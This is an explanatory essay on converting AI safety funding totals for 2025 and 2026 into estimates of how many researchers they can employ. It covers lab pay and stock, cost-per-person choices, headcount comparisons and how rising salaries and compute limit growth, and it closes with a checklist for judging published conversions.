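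When a researcher leaves a lab for a nonprofit, charities can lose money too. If the researcher would have donated $200,000 a year of lab pay, charities lose that amount and possibly a matching amount from Anthropic. The researcher's own loss depends on when they leave, because they keep the stock they have already earned and give up the rest. A nonprofit recruiting from a lab competes with the current value of that unearned stock, which after a rise like Anthropic's can be several times the expense recorded in the lab's accounts.

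Some researchers leave frontier labs for nonprofits despite the pay gap. In September 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google, both for METR. METR's salaries are high enough that neither move necessarily meant a large cut in cash pay, and a researcher who has already sold some shares can more easily afford to lose future stock. Two departures are too few to estimate how many others would give up stock to make the same move, and moving to FAR.AI would also mean a large salary cut.

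## Turning a funding total into a number of researchers

AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so McAleese estimated the size of their safety teams, multiplied it by salary and applied the multiplier of 2. This gave $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese put AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, at about $46 million in 2023, so the companies seemed to contribute about 70% as much.

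| Company | Safety team | Median gross salary | Cost per employee | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

Conjecture is a London startup, and the other three are frontier labs. These figures are out of date, since Anthropic had 164 employees in McAleese's data and about 5,300 in September 2026.

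The table's $600,000 figure for Anthropic should be $720,000, which is twice $360,000. (OpenAI's $600,000 is $580,000 rounded up.) With 25 people, the middle of Anthropic's range, the correction adds $3 million, or about a tenth of the total. Team size matters much more, because the top of the range is three or four times the bottom at every company.

The overall range is narrower than $12 million to $72 million, the sums of the four low and four high figures. McAleese used Guesstimate, which draws a random value for each input, and four random draws are rarely all low or all high. This is reasonable for team sizes, since an error at OpenAI has little to do with an error at DeepMind, but less so for the multiplier of 2, because if the true multiplier is 3, all four rows are too low.

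A bigger problem is that the estimate mixes two questions. McAleese wanted to know what the teams would cost if they were nonprofits like Redwood or MIRI, but used company salaries. The midpoints of the four ranges add up to 60 people, who would cost $21 million at $356,000 each, the estimate for a nonprofit employee based on 2023 salaries. An estimate of what the companies actually spend would have to include stock and the labs' own compute, and McAleese expected the total to be too low because it left out that compute. At $1.28 million each, Anthropic's average pay in the third quarter of 2026, the same 60 people would cost $77 million before compute. That is surely too much for 2023, and for Conjecture in any year, but the choice of question still changes the total by tens of millions of dollars, far more than the $3 million from the slip.

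### How much money there is

The funding listed for 2025 in the November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* adds up to about $566 million, and the amounts expected for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. An estimate on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, puts 2026 donations to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion, using a slightly stricter definition of what counts.

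The two totals for 2026 are fairly close, but their parts are not. The LessWrong estimate has $1.2 billion coming from Coefficient Giving and $400 million from everyone else. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has $1 billion and about $850 million. Three uncertain rows, worth $550 million together, may explain much of the difference:

- The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess about a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The foundation hasn't published a list of these grants.
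- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, gave $200 million as its aim for 2026 on a hiring page that it has since taken down.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, plans to give up to $100 million across all its causes, which include animal welfare.

Double counting matters much less here. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, a crowdfunding platform. All four have rows in the table. But BlueDot's row is only $11 million, and the fund had put just $2.8 million through Manifund by November. Removing both amounts would lower the total by less than 1%.

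Timing can distort the total far more, because a commitment can cover several years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion or more in 2026 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). The funder's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. If both count in full towards 2026, they add $138 million to that year's total but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. At $356,000 per employee, the full $138 million implies about 390 people, while the annual amount would pay for about 160.

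Grants from earlier years still pay some salaries in 2026, but commitments are growing so fast that these grants offset little of the money that 2026's grantees will spend later. The two amounts would balance if funders committed the same total every year.

### Dividing by a cost per person

The number of people that $1.6 billion could employ for a year depends mostly on whose cost goes into the division:

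| Cost per person | Whose cost it is | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Independent researcher on a stipend | 16,000 |
| $356,000 | Nonprofit employee, from 2023 salaries | 4,500 |
| $577,000 | New METR researcher in the middle of the 2026 pay range | 2,800 |
| $1.28 million | Average Anthropic employee, without compute | 1,250 |

The highest answer is almost 13 times the lowest, and neither is a sensible estimate of how many researchers the money will fund. The stipend is far too low a figure because most of the money goes to organisations, and the $1.28 million doesn't apply because donors don't pay Anthropic's staff. It is useful for other questions, such as how many people a philanthropist could hire by matching Anthropic's pay.

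The two middle rows are more realistic, but they are still calculated as if all the money reaches organisations employing researchers and everyone there does research. If 80% of it reaches such organisations and 60% of their staff are researchers, as in the invented example that introduced the formula, 4,500 falls to about 2,200 and 2,800 falls to about 1,300. Nobody has measured either percentage for the field as a whole. This method can't narrow the estimate much beyond 1,000 to 2,500 researchers, and accounting for the multi-year grants would lower it further.

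Dividing a funding total by the annual cost of a researcher gives a better estimate of how many people it could support than counting grants does. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, totaling $9.15 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Most were "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, enough for a trip or a few weeks of compute. At $100,000 per researcher, the total would support about 92 people for a year.

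### Comparing the answer with the field

Another check is to count the people already working on AI safety. In September 2025 McAleese listed every organisation he could find, using web searches and an AI research tool, and estimated the FTEs at each from its website. He arrived at about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in total.

That rules out the top row of the table, since 16,000 people would be nearly 15 times the size of the field a year earlier. The nonprofit figure gives a more plausible result for 2025. At $356,000 each, $566 million would employ about 1,600 people.

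Dividing 2025 funding directly by the count gives about $515,000 per person. That number is plausible, but it isn't a cost per researcher, because the count includes people the funding doesn't pay. About 110 of the 1,100 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, and another 135 or so work for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Their employers pay them regardless of how much philanthropists give. Without these two groups, the figure is about $660,000. It would rise further without the academics and startup employees on the lists who have other sources of money.

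Much of the money pays for things other than the people on McAleese's lists. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and helps new organisations start, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. BlueDot received a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025. Neither organisation is on the lists, so their grants raise the funding total without adding anyone to the count. Grants that pay for compute have the same effect. The count of 1,100 also includes people in policy and advocacy, so even if the funding and staff matched exactly, dividing one by the other would give the average cost of an employee in the field. A technical researcher could cost a good deal more.

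McAleese's count probably leaves out more researchers than it wrongly includes, but nobody knows how many more. An academic who works on technical safety objected that many people do such research at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed that he had really counted the staff of known organisations. He listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTEs, but a reader who worked there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on governing the most advanced AI. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one entry and 40 in the other.

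### What a researcher costs and what one is worth

Some figures measure how much people value a researcher, though they look like costs per researcher. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to compare the value of various goods with that of one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. The goods included a new AI journalist and a year of a think tank's work. Alexander kept 50 of the 61 responses and disqualified the rest, mostly for failing a comprehension question.

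One of the goods was $1 million in the hands of a capable grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer was that this was worth eight extra researchers, or $125,000 per researcher, which Alexander rounded to $100,000. The answers varied widely, and Alexander recommended them only as a very rough starting point.

Dividing $1.6 billion by $125,000 to get 12,800 researchers is a mistake, because the respondents were valuing the one-time creation of a researcher, who then needs a salary every year. At $356,000 a year, five years of employment cost about $1.8 million. No one asked the respondents what training costs, either. Someone from MATS replied that $100,000 was four to five times the actual cost of adding one person to a cohort, which implies a cost of $20,000 to $25,000.

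If a place costs $25,000 and produces something worth $100,000, MATS looks like good value. Another commenter objected that the survey had asked about a typical graduate, whereas extra money pays for the next person on the waiting list, who is probably weaker. Most participants have also spent dozens or hundreds of hours reading and attending events before they apply, and those events cost money too. The MATS employee answered that applicants don't form a single queue, because mentors choose by different criteria, and an extra place sometimes lets the programme accept a mentor it would otherwise have turned away. He thought that even with a single queue, the ratio of value to cost would fall only to three or four. The objection about earlier costs seems stronger, since a training place is cheap partly because other organisations have already found and prepared the person who fills it.

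A figure from the Center for AI Safety is even more misleading if read as a cost. Its model of training programmes included, for comparison, a scientist funded for one year at $500,000. The Center counted that single year of work as 84 "quality-adjusted research years", or about $6,000 per year of research. It assumed the scientist was ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as its benchmark, then applied some discounts. That may be a reasonable way to compare programmes, but anyone budgeting for the scientist would still need $500,000.

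### Why staff numbers grow more slowly than funding

All these conversions assume that the next thousand researchers will cost the same as the last thousand. That is reasonable for a donor giving $1 million, but doubtful for a field whose funding may triple in a year. McAleese found technical staff growing by about 21% a year, while Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. Part of this gap exists because organisations take months to hire after receiving a grant, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

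Suitable candidates are scarce, at least for senior roles. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and McAleese concluded that the field was short of experienced researchers who could mentor others or start a programme like MATS. Nonprofits can use extra funding to hire such people away from frontier labs, but not to train new ones quickly. Junior candidates seem plentiful, since MATS accepted about 60 of 460 applicants for its summer 2023 programme. The organisations that have grown fastest may be those that need the fewest senior researchers. BlueDot grew from 6 staff to 20 in six months, and Kairos doubled in the same time. Both train or support other people, so their growth should add researchers later.

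When employers compete for a limited number of candidates, pay rises. If the cost per person rises in proportion to the number of people employed, N, then each person costs k × N, where k is a constant, and the total budget is k × N². Doubling the budget then multiplies N by √2, so it pays for only about 41% more people.

For example, suppose a budget of $40 million pays for 100 staff at $400,000 each. Doubling it to $80 million pays for 141 people at about $566,000 each. The additional $40 million adds 41 people, at almost $1 million each, because much of it goes to raises for the original 100. Under the same assumption, an increase from $566 million to $1.6 billion would pay for 68% more people, compared with 183% more if pay stayed constant.

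Nobody has measured how quickly pay in AI safety rises with hiring, but assuming that it rises in proportion to staff numbers is probably towards the pessimistic end. If the cost per person rises only half as fast as staff numbers, doubling the budget pays for about 59% more people. The cost per person would rise less if organizations recruited from outside the field, and more if they bid against frontier labs.

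Compute can also take up a growing share of the budget. Suppose an organisation's budget doubles and the share spent on compute rises from 20% to 40%. The money left for everything else then rises by only half. If the cost per person also rises in proportion to headcount, the organisation can employ only about 22% more people.

Redwood shows how far off a conversion based on old costs could be. It reported six employees on its 2024 tax return and cost $374,000 per employee that year. At that rate, the recommended grant of at least $35 million a year would pay for about 94 people. But Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan for more compute and for salaries that can compete for top talent. If each person costs $1 million, the grant would pay for 35.

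Epoch AI's staff may grow about as fast as its funding. Its new grant is about $23 million a year, at least 2.7 times Coefficient Giving's average yearly support over the previous four years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. It is unclear how much of that capacity will be staff.

In the longer run, the conversion could stop being useful. The source of the $1.6 billion estimate expects AI systems to eventually do much of the research, and would tentatively spend most of the available money on compute at that point. That spending would fund safety research without employing many researchers.

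### Judging a published conversion

- Find out whether the total is one year's spending or includes promises for later years. If it includes promises, divide each large grant by the number of years it covers.
- Check the biggest funder before the small ones. Coefficient Giving makes up more than half of the expected total for 2026, so a 15% error there is larger than the seven smallest rows combined.
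- Match the cost to the people. A stipend, a nonprofit's cost per employee and a lab's pay with stock answer different questions, and a figure from 2023 is already too low for many jobs.
- Make sure that the calculation allows for support staff only once.
- Be suspicious of any figure that comes from a survey of what researchers are worth.
- Compare the answer with a count of people. If it is several times the size of the known field, either the cost is too low or the money can't all go on hiring.
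- Redo the division with a cost per person 50% higher. The answer falls by a third, and a conclusion that can't survive that is too fragile to guide a donation.
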